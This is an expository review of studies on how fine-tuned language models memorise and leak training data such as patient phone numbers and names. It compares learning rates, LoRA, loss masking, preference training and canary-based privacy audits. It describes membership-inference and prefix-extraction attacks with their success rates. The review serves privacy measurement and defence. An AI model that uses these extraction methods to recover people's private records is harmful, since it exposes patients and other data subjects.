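Long training also badly degrades the model. In one pair of runs on the essays, the AUC of the probability score rose from 0.94 to 1.00, while the loss on new essays more than tripled. Developers are unlikely to deploy such a model, so memorisation at the validation minimum matters more in practice. It can be considerable, and it can depend on which of two checkpoints with nearly equal validation loss is chosen. In two runs of a 1-billion-parameter model on the essays, the validation losses after the first and second epochs were almost the same, but one checkpoint leaked about twice as much as the other.

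In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) found the same problem in larger models. They fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs, and counted how often a model exactly reproduced the next 20 tokens of a training example. The count rose steeply in the first few epochs, often well before the validation loss reached its minimum. A 20-token match is weaker evidence of memorisation than the usual 50-token match, so some of these completions may have been predictable text.

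### Learning rate

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues stopped every run at its own validation minimum and found that higher learning rates led to more memorisation in 14 of the 15 series of runs they compared. Longer training doesn't explain this. On the essays, the 70-million-parameter model memorised least at the lowest rate, even though it trained for nine or ten epochs at that rate and three to five at higher ones.

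A higher learning rate also moves the model further in each epoch, so the team compared runs at equal training loss, when they fitted the training data equally well. The higher rates still led to more memorisation. On the clinical cases, the nAUC of the probability score differed by 0.3 to 0.4 between the lowest and highest rates, even after training loss was close to zero in every run.

The gap was at most about 0.1 for the target reference advantage. A high learning rate makes a model more confident about everything it learns, but the reference model trains at the same rate, so comparing the two cancels out this general confidence. An attacker who has only the released model can't make that comparison, so the larger gap is the relevant one for them.

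The team proposes that a large step stores more of an example's details before updates from other examples overwrite them, but it has not tested this directly. A related experiment gave mixed results. In normal training, each update averages over a batch of 16 clinical cases. When the team made one full-sized update per case, a single pass led to as much memorisation as 70 epochs of normal training at the same learning rate. On the essays, several epochs of normal training led to more memorisation than a single pass with one update per essay. Essays are long and have few sensitive tokens, so one update stores little of the sensitive content.

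Even without knowing the reason for the result, a clinic can act on it by using the lowest learning rate that still gives the accuracy it needs.

### Fewer examples and harder tasks

Smaller training sets led to more memorisation of each record on all three datasets. After prolonged training on the files of 20 applicants, a model assigned secrets from its training data about 5,500 times the probability of unseen ones. With 2,198 applicants, the ratio was 2.7.

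Early stopping did not consistently allow more passes over smaller datasets, so extra passes are unlikely to explain the whole difference. For the hardest version of the applicant task, the validation minimum came after 20 epochs with 20 applicants, 30 with 100 and 16 with 2,198. Smaller sets of essays did not tend to train longer either. Smaller sets of clinical cases did, so extra passes may explain part of the effect there. Otherwise, the likely reasons are that each record in a small dataset contributes a larger share of the updates and that the model has fewer common patterns to learn from. A clinic that fine-tunes on 200 notes instead of 10,000 therefore puts fewer patients at risk, but the risk to each is probably greater.

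To isolate the effect of difficulty, the team used the applicant files in which a hidden rule determines each portal number, and changed only that rule. The easiest of the five rules was a small lookup table. The hardest was a weighted sum of six details that wraps around at 10,000, so similar applicants get unrelated numbers. Models learned only the easiest rule.

With the other four, the models began to store the numbers. After long training on 1,000 applicants, some of them reproduced the exact portal numbers of 15% to 20% of the training applicants in the closed-book test, but none of the unseen applicants' numbers. Stopping at the validation minimum prevented this exact reproduction but not all memorisation, because the scores were still higher for each unlearnable rule than for the learnable one. In a separate run of 425 epochs on 200 applicants, the simple probability score identified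 93% of the training secrets at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Twenty unpredictable numbers among ordinary files

Real records mix predictable text with details that follow no rule. The team built an extreme version of this mix from 2,000 examples. In 1,980 of them, the model had to copy contact details out of an applicant's file, which is easy to learn. The other 20 asked for the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the file. For comparison, the team also trained models on 20 favourite-number examples alone.

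The nAUC scores were close to perfect in both cases, but the models differed in how strongly they had stored the numbers. For the 70-million-parameter model, the probability of the true number, relative to the reference model's, was 66 times higher when the 20 examples were part of the mixture than when the model trained on them alone. For the 160-million-parameter model, it was 15 times higher. With the mixture, exact extraction was also seven times as frequent in the smaller model and twice as frequent in the larger one. These figures are rough because results varied widely between runs. In three runs of the smaller model on the mixture, the true numbers were 99, 2,459 and 8,671 times as probable as under the reference model.

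The difference came from when training stopped. A model trained on the 20 random numbers alone learned nothing that helped with new applicants, so its validation loss stopped improving after one epoch and training ended. With the mixture, validation loss kept improving for about ten epochs as the model got better at copying contact details, and each epoch was another pass over the 20 numbers. When the random numbers made up 5% or 10% of the examples, the mixture no longer made a difference.

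The validation curve gives no warning of this, because it measures the loss on applicants outside the training set, where the stored numbers are no help. They can do some damage, if the model becomes confident about wrong numbers for new applicants, but the average hides it. Suppose that in one epoch the loss falls by 0.05 bits on ordinary files and rises by 2 bits on favourite numbers, which make up 1% of the validation set. The average changes by

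$$0.99 \times (-0.05) + 0.01 \times 2 \approx -0.03 \text{ bits}.$$

The validation loss still falls, so training continues.

A second set of mixtures supports this explanation. When the team placed 20 clinical cases among 2,000 learnable applicant files, the model gave the diagnoses 4,417 times the reference's probability, compared with 5.1 times when it trained on the 20 cases alone. When most of the examples were unlearnable, training stopped after three or four epochs and the model barely memorised the minority. Training for many epochs is not always enough to cause memorisation. With a low learning rate, a model's memorisation stayed at chance level through 129 epochs on one of these mixtures. Each of these results comes from a single run.

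The essays are a milder case of the same problem. Most of an essay is learnable prose, which determines when training stops, but the email addresses and phone numbers in it are close to random. Memorisation of these details rose from the start of training. In the contact-details task, where the secret is the whole answer, memorisation stayed flat until validation loss reached its minimum.

The mixture effect disappeared in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, because they learned the easy majority within one or two epochs. Larger models may therefore avoid this effect, but they may also need fewer passes over the data to memorise it. On the essays, the 1-billion-parameter model memorised more than the 70-million-parameter one, and faster.

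### Model size

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of model size at the validation minimum. With 20 clinical cases, the average nAUC rose from about 0.3 in the smallest model to about 0.8 in models with 410 million parameters or more. With the hidden-rule files, three model sizes all scored about 0.25. On the essays, the largest model memorised more than the other sizes when all had the same learning rate, but less than the others when the team gave it a lower one.

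Other experiments do show an increase with size. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned five Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each had one epoch on a million short sequences, with the same settings for every size. They counted a sequence as memorised if the fine-tuned model, given the first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly and the original model didn't. The share of memorised sequences $m$ grew as a power of the number of parameters $N$:

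$$m \propto N^{b}, \qquad b = 0.39 \text{ to } 0.83.$$

A tenfold increase in size therefore multiplied the share by about 2.5 for chatbot conversations, 2.7 for computer code and 6.8 for general web text. These estimates are imprecise, especially for conversations and code, because they come from only five sizes. Slack and Al Moubayed also found more memorisation in larger models. On average, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia memorised 12.2% of examples and a 12-billion-parameter one memorised 21.8%.

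These findings are compatible because Borkar and colleagues used one learning rate for all model sizes, and the largest essay model also memorised most under that condition. The models Borkar and colleagues tested were also much larger overall. A clinic that moves to a bigger model without changing its other settings should expect more memorisation, but a lower learning rate may offset the increase.

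### Repeated records

A patient's phone number may appear in several notes. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) measured the effect of such repetition using a public collection of emails from the energy company Enron. The training set combined 14,500 ordinary emails with 2,000 that contained a phone number. Half of these 2,000 appeared once, and the rest appeared two, three, four or five times, with 250 emails at each level.

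They fine-tuned two small models with LoRA for three epochs, so even a phone number that appeared only once in the data was used in training three times. They then prompted each model with the part of an email before the phone number and generated the most likely token at each step. Only an exact reproduction of all the digits counted as a success.

| Copies in the training set | Times seen in training | Extracted from Llama 3.2 1B | Extracted from Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
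|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 33.5% | 44.8% |
| 2 | 6 | 37.6% | 60.8% |
| 3 | 9 | 68.0% | 87.6% |
| 4 | 12 | 65.2% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 15 | 73.6% | 94.4% |

With 250 emails per level, the small drop for Llama between three and four copies could be due to chance. The attacker can also often tell which answers are right, because the model gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 91% of the time.

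The rates in the first row are surprisingly high for single copies. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models change during training, concludes from earlier research that models need substantial repetition to memorise text verbatim in pretraining. A fine-tuning set is far smaller, and the model usually passes over it several times, which probably explains much of the difference. A phone number is also much shorter than the passages that pretraining studies test. But Al Sahili and colleagues don't report the models' extraction rates before fine-tuning. The Enron emails have been public for two decades, so the models may already have memorised some of the numbers, and others may recur in signatures elsewhere in the emails. The increase with repetition is therefore more reliable than the single-copy rates of 33.5% and 44.8%.

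Whether a model memorises a secret depends on the secret's position as well as the number of copies. Developers who fine-tune a chatbot often compute the loss only on its replies. *Unmasking the Secret Code* explains that this trains the model to predict secrets in the replies, while secrets in the user's messages serve only as context. Borkar and colleagues cite that study for the finding that repetition alone doesn't explain which secrets a model memorises.

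### Predicting which records a model will memorise

Measuring memorisation record by record normally requires many training runs, and by then the model has already stored the data. In *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024) identify records vulnerable to memorisation early and with less computation. Their models answer multiple-choice questions, so each record consists of a question and a label.

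They pause training when the median training loss has fallen by 95%, which happened within the first half of an epoch. By then the model has learned the easy patterns. They run every record through it and collect $x$, the list of numbers in the model's last layer from which it predicts the label $y$. Then they check whether $x$ and $y$ fit together, given the rest of the dataset:

$$\text{PSMI}(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\log \frac{p(\theta^{T}x,\, y)}{p(\theta^{T}x)\, p(y)}\right].$$

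The average runs over random directions $\theta$, each of which reduces $x$ to a single number. The result is positive if records with similar $x$ tend to have the same label, and zero or negative if the label is unexpected. A model can't derive an unexpected label from the patterns it has learned, so it tends to memorise the label, as the long-tail argument predicts. The method flags every record with a value of zero or less.

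To check the predictions, the team finished training and ran a strong membership attack with 100 comparison models. It counted a record as memorised if the attack rated it at least 55 times as likely to be a member as a non-member. Across five combinations of dataset and 7-billion-parameter model, the method caught 65.8% of the memorised records on average and wrongly flagged 23.3% of the others. It used about two-thirds of an epoch of computing, compared with 100 epochs for the full attack. The models had not yet memorised the flagged records when the team paused training, so a developer could still remove them.

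Because memorised records are rare, most flags are false alarms. In one experiment, the model memorised 2.8% of the records. If the same share applied to the clinic's 10,000 notes, the method would catch about 184 of the 280 memorised notes and flag about 2,265 others. The clinic would have to review about a quarter of its notes and would still miss about a third of the memorised ones. Dentan and colleagues tested only models that choose a label, so their results don't show whether the method works for a model that writes text.

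For models that write text, Slack and Al Moubayed count how many of the four-, five- and six-token phrases in the true continuation appear in the model's output after each training epoch. Passages that the model later reproduced in full usually had higher counts in the epoch before. When they stopped training once the average count passed a threshold, verbatim memorisation fell by more than half, but performance also fell somewhat.

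Before fine-tuning starts, Borkar and colleagues predict which sequences a model will memorise. They measure how compressible each sequence is, how well the original model predicts it, and how much one trial training step on it lowers its loss. A classifier trained on the results of one earlier fine-tuning run uses these measurements to estimate each sequence's risk of being memorised. On general web text, the 1% of sequences with the highest predicted risk included 92% to 99% of the sequences the models later memorised. On chatbot conversations, where memorisation was far more common, the top 1% included only 7% to 9%.

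The classifier finds a very different kind of record from the method of Dentan and colleagues, which detects labels that don't fit the learned patterns. Sequences the models memorised verbatim were, on average, more predictable than others from the start and usually shared more phrases with the rest of the fine-tuning data. In one group of mathematical web pages, the eight-token phrases in a typical memorised passage occurred about 4,700 times elsewhere in the data, compared with 35 times for similar passages the model hadn't memorised.

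The difference comes largely from the definitions of memorisation. A test for exact 50-token matches is more likely to find standard wording, such as an email disclaimer, while a membership attack detects records whose presence in the training data changes the model. If the clinic ran the classifier on its notes, the top of the list might be mostly standard phrases from referral letters. A note from which the model will memorise only a four-digit patient code could be far down the list.

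## Experiments comparing fine-tuning methods and the text being trained on

The clinic also has to choose which of the model's weights to train and which part of each note to compute the loss on. Both choices affect memorisation. A fair comparison between methods has to check that the models have learned equally well, because a method that learns slowly also memorises slowly.

### Training only the output head

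The output head is a language model's last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for each possible next token. Training only this layer takes less computation and changes fewer weights than training the whole model, but Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*, found that it led to more memorisation. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using several methods, including adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted into an otherwise frozen model. They then compared versions with similar perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts new text.

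| What the training changed | Trainable weights | Perplexity on new Wikipedia text | Training texts identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 124.4 million | 23.1 | 19.2% |
| Output head only | 38.6 million | 23.9 | 81.6% |
| Larger adapters | 7.1 million | 23.6 | 16.8% |
| Smaller adapters | 0.9 million | 21.8 | 15.2% |

The membership attack wrongly flagged up to 10% of unseen texts, so random guessing would identify about 10% of the training texts.

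Training half of the model's inner layers, about 42 million weights, gave a better balance of perplexity and leakage than training the head, so the number of trainable weights can't explain the result for the head. The team suggests that the position of the weights matters. Training the head improves predictions on new text slowly, so the model has more time to memorise before it reaches a given perplexity.

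The larger adapters did worse on a different test, in which 50 copies of a six-digit secret were planted in a set of emails. The secret's exposure, which has a maximum of about 20 bits, was 14.5 bits with the larger adapters, 10.8 with head fine-tuning, 1.4 with full fine-tuning and 0.8 with the smaller adapters.

### LoRA and learned prompts

*Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared more recent methods. Some of these leave the model's weights unchanged and train only a short series of vectors that the model processes along with the user's text, like a prompt made of numbers. The table gives the AUC of the simple loss-based membership attack after five epochs on Wikipedia text, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

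| Model | All weights | Output head | LoRA | Learned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.49–0.50 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.48–0.50 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48–0.49 |

Hou and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the head leaked less than full fine-tuning, the reverse of what Mireshghallah and colleagues found in 2022. The two findings are compatible because Hou and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of epochs for every method, whereas Mireshghallah and colleagues compared models with matched perplexity. A method that learns more slowly will have both learned and memorised less after the same amount of training.

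Slow learning does not fully explain why the attack does worse on learned prompts. On Llama 2, prompt tuning reached a lower perplexity than LoRA on both Wikipedia text (8.0 against 8.3) and news summaries (4.2 against 4.5), yet the attack did little better than guessing. The exception was a task in which the model turns structured facts into sentences, where the attack's AUC was 0.58 to 0.63 with learned prompts, still well below the 0.85 with LoRA.

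Hou and colleagues base their explanation on an earlier mathematical result about attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different tokens. Adding one learned vector changes the output of an attention layer at position $i$ to

$$\text{new output}_i = a_i\, b + (1 - a_i)\,\text{old output}_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the share of attention that goes to the learned vector, and $b$ is a direction that training chooses and that is the same for every input. The vector can push the model towards a task, but it can't change how the layer weighs the words of a note against each other. This makes it hard to store which phone number goes with which patient. The result covers a single layer, however, and an AUC near 0.5 can still hide a few exposed people.

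LoRA looked even safer in Wang and Li's *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers, generated 1,000 texts from each model without giving it any part of a paper, and checked the texts with plagiarism-detection software. With full fine-tuning and 20 copies of each training example, the software flagged more than half of the texts as paraphrases of the training data. With LoRA, it flagged almost none, whatever the model size or number of copies.

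### LoRA in federated learning

Federated learning lets several hospitals train a model together without sharing their notes. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changed weights to a central server. The server averages the changes and returns the combined model for another round. Every hospital therefore receives a model that may have memorised the other hospitals' notes.

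In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) simulated federated learning with three participants. They mixed real, de-identified medical records into sets of medical exam questions and included some of the records ten times. After five rounds, they prompted the model with 10 to 500 tokens of a record and checked whether it produced the next 50. LoRA reduced memorisation by up to a factor of ten compared with full fine-tuning, with similar accuracy on medical questions. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method, unlike Hou and colleagues or Wang and Li.

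LoRA's benefit varied by model and dataset. It helped less with Mistral 7B than with Llama 2 7B, although the two models are about the same size. In non-federated training, LoRA cut the share of passages that a 70-billion-parameter Llama reproduced almost word for word from 55% to 17% for legal summaries, but only from 55% to 50% for financial questions. Federated training also usually reduced memorisation somewhat, but fully fine-tuned models still leaked heavily.

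### Why LoRA often memorises less

LoRA could show less memorisation because it has less room to store details, because the learning rate didn't suit it, or because the tests missed what it had stored. There is evidence for all three explanations.

The best evidence for the effect of limited capacity comes from Bossy and colleagues, who varied the LoRA's rank and therefore its number of trainable weights. The table shows how often a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reproduced passages almost word for word.

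| What the training changed | Records included once | Records included ten times | Accuracy on medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | 1.3% | 2% | 50.9% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 1.7% | 6% | 51.2% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 2.6% | 38% | 51.1% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 3.5% | 58% | 54.2% |
| LoRA, rank 1,024 | 4.1% | 62% | 53.0% |
| All weights | 4.2% | 62% | 53.8% |

At rank 1,024, LoRA no longer had any advantage. The team lowered the learning rate as the rank rose, which would normally reduce memorisation, so the learning rate is unlikely to explain the increase.

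Settings other than rank also matter. In other experiments with the same model and a default rank of 16, the same paper reports 29% and 42% for records included ten times, rather than 6%. Those experiments used a different scaling factor, which sets how strongly the LoRA affects the model, and may have used a different learning rate. Changes like these can evidently matter as much as a large change in rank. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also cites evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning.

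This makes comparisons at a single learning rate hard to interpret. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so using one rate for both can leave the LoRA model undertrained. In the experiments by Hou and colleagues, LoRA trained roughly 5 million weights in GPT-2 XL and 8 million in Llama 2 7B, yet the attack's AUC was 0.49 on GPT-2 XL and 0.79 on Llama 2 7B. The number of trained weights differed by less than a factor of two, which seems too little to explain the gap by itself.

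The tests also differ in what they can detect. Wang and Li's test counts paraphrases as well as exact copies, but it detects only what a model writes without a prompt, so a model could pass even if it had stored thousands of phone numbers. When Al Sahili and colleagues prompted LoRA-trained models with the start of an email, they recovered a third or more of the phone numbers that appeared only once in the training set.

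LoRA has enough capacity to memorise short secrets. In *How LoRA Remembers?*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained models to recall the number that goes with each name in an artificial phone book. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 recalled 2% of the numbers exactly at rank 1, 85% at rank 16 and 100% at rank 64. An 8-billion-parameter Llama recalled only 59% at rank 64, because ordinary training did not use the LoRA's full capacity. A training method that concentrated on the tokens not yet learned raised this to 100% at the same rank.

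A clinic that chooses a low-rank LoRA will therefore probably get less memorisation, often with little loss of accuracy, but it still has to test the finished model. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports substantial memorisation after 20 epochs of LoRA training, although joining training examples into longer sequences greatly reduced it.

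### The task and the part of the record that the loss covers

Many fine-tuning examples pair an input, such as a patient's note, with an answer, such as a diagnosis. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence in *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* that the task affects how much of the input a model memorises. They prompted T5, an older Google model, with the start of training inputs and counted outputs that copied, paraphrased or condensed the rest of any training input.

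| Task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 13.98% | 22.33% |
| Answering patients' questions | 1.60% | 8.27% |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 0.78% | 0.80% |
| Reading comprehension | 0.08% | 0.15% |
| Translation | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Because different tasks used different texts, another experiment used the same clothing reviews to train one model to summarise and another to classify. The summarisation model memorised more. A summary needs information from the whole text, while a few words are often enough to tell whether a review is positive. Consistent with this explanation, the models' attention was spread across the input for summaries and dialogue but concentrated on a few words for classification. However, almost all of the increase came from paraphrases, many of which the detection software identified with low confidence. Exact copying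 rose only from 3.58% to 4.23% for summaries and not at all for dialogue.

Whether the loss covers the input probably matters more for a phone number. If the clinic computes the loss on both the note and the diagnosis, the model can lower the loss by memorising the patient's phone number. If the loss covers only the diagnosis, the phone number affects training only through its effect on the predicted diagnosis.

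*Unmasking the Secret Code*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, supports this reasoning. The researchers trained models to rewrite informal emails, with a four-digit code at the end of each planted answer. When the code was also visible in the input, the models learned to copy it and usually couldn't recall it once it was removed from the input, even after extensive repetition in training. When the code was hidden in the input, the models had to store it and could recall it after far fewer repetitions. In both cases the loss was computed only on the answers, so these results are indirect evidence about the effect of computing the loss on inputs.

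The clinic can therefore reduce the pressure to memorise the inputs by computing the loss only on diagnoses. This won't protect private details in the diagnoses, and some details from the inputs may still leak.

### Names that appear only in the input

Szep and colleagues measured this remaining leakage. They fine-tuned models on inputs full of personal details, for tasks that required none in the answers. Their main model was a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which they trained with a memory-saving version of LoRA for up to 25 epochs. The table shows the results of their true-prefix test for names.

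| Dataset | Task | Correct names before fine-tuning | Correct names after |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30,000 synthetic financial documents in seven languages | Choose one of 52 document types | 3,402 | 3,601 |
| 2,553 German pathology reports | Fill in five fields about a tumour | 0 | 0 |
| 26,306 German discharge summaries | Write a follow-up plan | 1 | 1 |

The original model had never trained on these datasets, so its correct answers were mostly guesses. Personal details in the synthetic documents are easy to guess because the documents often use stock names such as "John Doe". Across all types of personal detail in these documents, the success rate rose only from 10.0% to 11.3%. The classification dataset leaked most, so the task didn't have the effect that the older T5 results would suggest.

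For the discharge summaries, the team made the test easier by also giving the first letter of each name. Counting repeats, the original model then produced 25 correct names, and five separately fine-tuned models produced between 29 and 91. The number of different names was 15 before fine-tuning and 12 to 15 after, so the increase came from more repetition.

The looser count, which accepts any name from the dataset, can be very misleading. When Szep and colleagues presented the test as a data-recovery task, the fine-tuned model produced 46,186 such names, compared with 1,604 from the plain prefix. They conclude that the plain test greatly underestimates memorisation, but the original model, which had not seen the summaries, produced 45,637 names with the same prompt, so the prompt mainly made both models write more names.

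Low leak counts can also be misleading. The team had replaced personal details in the follow-up plans with placeholders, and the fine-tuned model learned to write these, producing 4,507 in its outputs, up from 1,788. The test finds no leak where the model writes a placeholder, but the name may still be stored in the weights. The fine-tuned model gave the true names a higher probability than the original model did.

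Szep and colleagues don't report whether the loss covered the inputs, so it's impossible to tell whether the model was trained to predict the names or whether they leaked through their effect on the answers.

**Languages.** The model revealed more personal details from the synthetic documents in English and Spanish than from those in German, Italian or Swedish. The differences were about 3 to 4 percentage points and held across three training runs. Extraction was measured after fine-tuning, so part of the differences may come from names being easier to guess in some languages.

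**Model size.** Larger models tended to produce more correct names from the discharge summaries, but often did so even before fine-tuning. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma produced 51 correct names before fine-tuning and 40 after, while a 1-billion-parameter Gemma produced 4 before and 3 after. When the models were given the first letter, the count rose after fine-tuning in all four models below 4 billion parameters and fell in all three larger ones. Most of these figures come from one training run per model. Across five runs of the small Llama, the looser count ranged from 376 to 2,925, so many of the differences between models could be due to chance.

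A higher LoRA rank made little difference. Raising it from 8 to 64 left the total number of correct names at 40, although the number of different names rose from 17 to 23. This is consistent with Bossy and colleagues' finding that models rarely reproduced records included only once, whatever the rank. Extra capacity has little effect if training does little to make the model use it.

### When repetition matters

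Szep and colleagues found only a weak link between how often a name occurred in the discharge summaries and how often they extracted it. The number of occurrences explained less than a quarter of the variation between names ($R^2$ = 0.237). On average, a name was extracted one more time for about every 21 additional occurrences. By contrast, in the email experiment by Al Sahili and colleagues, the extraction rate more than doubled when the number of copies rose from one to five.

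The experiments differed in what was repeated. Al Sahili and colleagues repeated whole emails, so the same text preceded the same phone number each time, and every copy strengthened the association between them. A surgeon's name, by contrast, may appear in hundreds of discharge summaries, each time after a different passage. Those occurrences can make the model more likely to produce the name in general without helping it link the name to any particular patient.

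The texts also differed in whether storing them helped the model with its task. Names in page headers were among the most frequent in the summaries but were irrelevant to the follow-up plans, and the model memorised them only when the team raised the learning rate about tenfold. The experiments with visible and hidden codes also showed that repeating a secret has little effect on memorisation when the model can complete its task without storing it.

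An $R^2$ of 0.237 corresponds to a moderate correlation of about 0.49, so it doesn't rule out an effect of repetition. The figure comes from a single training run with the first letter of each name given. Any name in the dataset counts as a hit, so lucky guesses of common names add to the count, and the result may not hold for names that the model links to the right patient.

Even for planted secrets, the effect of repetition depends on the rest of the training data. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, codes that appeared twice had above-chance exposure when the training set also contained codes that appeared up to 64 times, but chance-level exposure when every code appeared only twice. The model may have learned from the frequent codes to recall codes in general. A code that appears a few times near the end of training can also be memorised more strongly than one that appears more often near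 the start.

The clinic should therefore worry most about duplicated notes and about details that always follow the same text, such as a phone number in a patient's standard contact block. Counting how often each name occurs will miss much of the risk.

### After preference training

Developers often follow fine-tuning with preference training, which shows the model pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Szep and colleagues used a common form, direct preference optimisation, to discourage leaks. In each pair, the rejected response was the original text and the preferred response was the same text with personal details masked.

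The effect depended strongly on the model. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the number of outputs containing any name from the discharge summaries fell from 5,469 to 18, and correct names fell from 8 to 0. The quality score for its follow-up plans fell from 0.74 to 0.70. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the number of such outputs fell from 4,803 to 532, but 4 of the 6 correct names remained. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average number of such outputs over five runs fell only from 1,562 to 1,343, a small change compared with the differences between runs.

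Memorised names can thus survive even preference training that specifically targets them. Preference training for helpfulness or politeness doesn't directly reward withholding names, so the clinic can't assume that it would offer the same protection. The large drop in the 8-billion-parameter model also doesn't show that the names are no longer stored in its weights, because the model may only have learned to write a mask in place of a name.

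## Deliberate memorisation by the model's owner: audits and fact retention

Some owners want a model to memorise more than it otherwise would. An auditor plants secrets that are easy to memorise, because they show more clearly how much a training method can leak. A clinic may want its model to reproduce certain facts exactly, such as the drug doses in its treatment guidelines.

### Choosing training settings with canaries

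Carlini and colleagues intended canaries to help developers choose between training methods. In one comparison, they trained two versions of a word-prediction model with different settings to almost the same accuracy. They could extract a canary that occurred nine times in the training data from one version, while the other memorised much less.

They tested Google's Smart Compose by planting canaries of five or seven random words between one and 10,000 times among a billion word sequences. The rarest canaries showed no sign of memorisation. Even with 10,000 copies, exposure reached about 10 bits, meaning the canary was roughly 1,000 times as likely as another random phrase but still far too unlikely to extract.

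In their experience, the wording around the secret made little difference, but the kind of randomness mattered a great deal. They recommend using canaries very unlike the rest of the data to estimate the worst case, and canaries that resemble it to estimate the average case.

### Turning an attack into a lower bound on epsilon

A proof of differential privacy gives an upper limit on $\varepsilon$, and an audit gives a lower one. Differential privacy holds an attack's true-positive rate (TPR) to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false-positive rate (FPR), plus $\delta$. An attack that achieves certain rates therefore shows that

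$$\varepsilon \geq \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) used this in *Debugging Differential Privacy* to check published code for training image classifiers, which had a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 0.21 and $\delta$ of 0.00001. They trained 100,000 models on a standard set of handwritten digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus one mislabelled digit. Their attack flagged a model as trained with the extra digit if its loss on that digit was below a fixed threshold. It flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the digit and 174 of those trained without it.

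These rates, 4.922% and 0.174%, give a bound of about 3.3. Some of that could be luck, so the team replaced them with the least favourable rates that were still plausible, 4.491% and 0.274%:

$$\varepsilon \geq \ln\frac{0.04491 - 0.00001}{0.00274} \approx 2.8.$$

This is more than ten times the claimed value. Differentially private training usually limits each record's effect on an update and then adds random noise, but a bug in this code made the noise too small by a factor equal to the number of images in a batch.

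An audit can refute a privacy guarantee in this way but can't confirm one, because even if the attack had failed, a different digit or a better attack might still have succeeded.

Few organisations could afford to train a large language model even a hundred times for an audit. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) showed how to test many canaries in a single run. The auditor prepares, say, 1,000 canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor scores every canary, for example by the model's loss on it, then guesses "included" for those with the strongest signs of memorisation and "left out" for those with the weakest, and makes no guess about the rest.

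Because the coin flips are independent, many canaries in one run can stand in for many runs with one canary. If training satisfies differential privacy with $\delta = 0$, each guess is right with a probability of at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1},$$

which is 73% for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 98% for $\varepsilon = 4$. An auditor who gets at least 81 of 100 guesses right can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that $\varepsilon$ is greater than 1.

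The number of guesses limits how high the bound can go. With 100 guesses, even a perfect score shows only that $\varepsilon$ is at least 2.99, at 99% confidence and a $\delta$ of 0.00001. Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier with a guaranteed $\varepsilon$ of 4 and obtained a lower bound of 1.8, although their auditor could see the weights throughout training. Part of such a gap comes from the auditing method. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) notes that the method gives loose bounds even for simple noise-adding procedures, however carefully the auditor tunes it. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) tries to get more information from a single run by using the approximate bell curve that canary scores follow.

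### Canaries that are easier to memorise

The bound also depends on the choice of canaries. Developers who planted random tokens in their models' training data had reported little memorisation, while other researchers were extracting real training text from similar models. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, attribute the discrepancy to the data being tested. Extraction finds the text a model has memorised best, which often doesn't include random canaries.

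Most of their canaries consist of an ordinary passage followed by a single secret token. They tried using one of the rarest tokens in the fine-tuning data, a token from a pair that almost never occurs together, and a token to which the original model assigns a very low probability at that point. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) had already used tokens that were absent from the fine-tuning data. Panda and colleagues went further by adding new tokens to the model's vocabulary. Each token has its own row of weights, which barely changes unless the token appears in training, so a model trained on a new token behaves very differently from one that wasn't.

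The table shows the share of canaries that a simple loss-based attack, at a 1% false-positive rate, identified after fine-tuning on conversations in which people describe themselves. Training used each canary about once.

| Model | Random token | Rare token | Rare pair | Unlikely token | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 4.2% | 15.0% | 19.2% | 7.2% | 49.6% |
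| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 19.8% | 22.0% | 25.8% | 18.6% | 46.0% |
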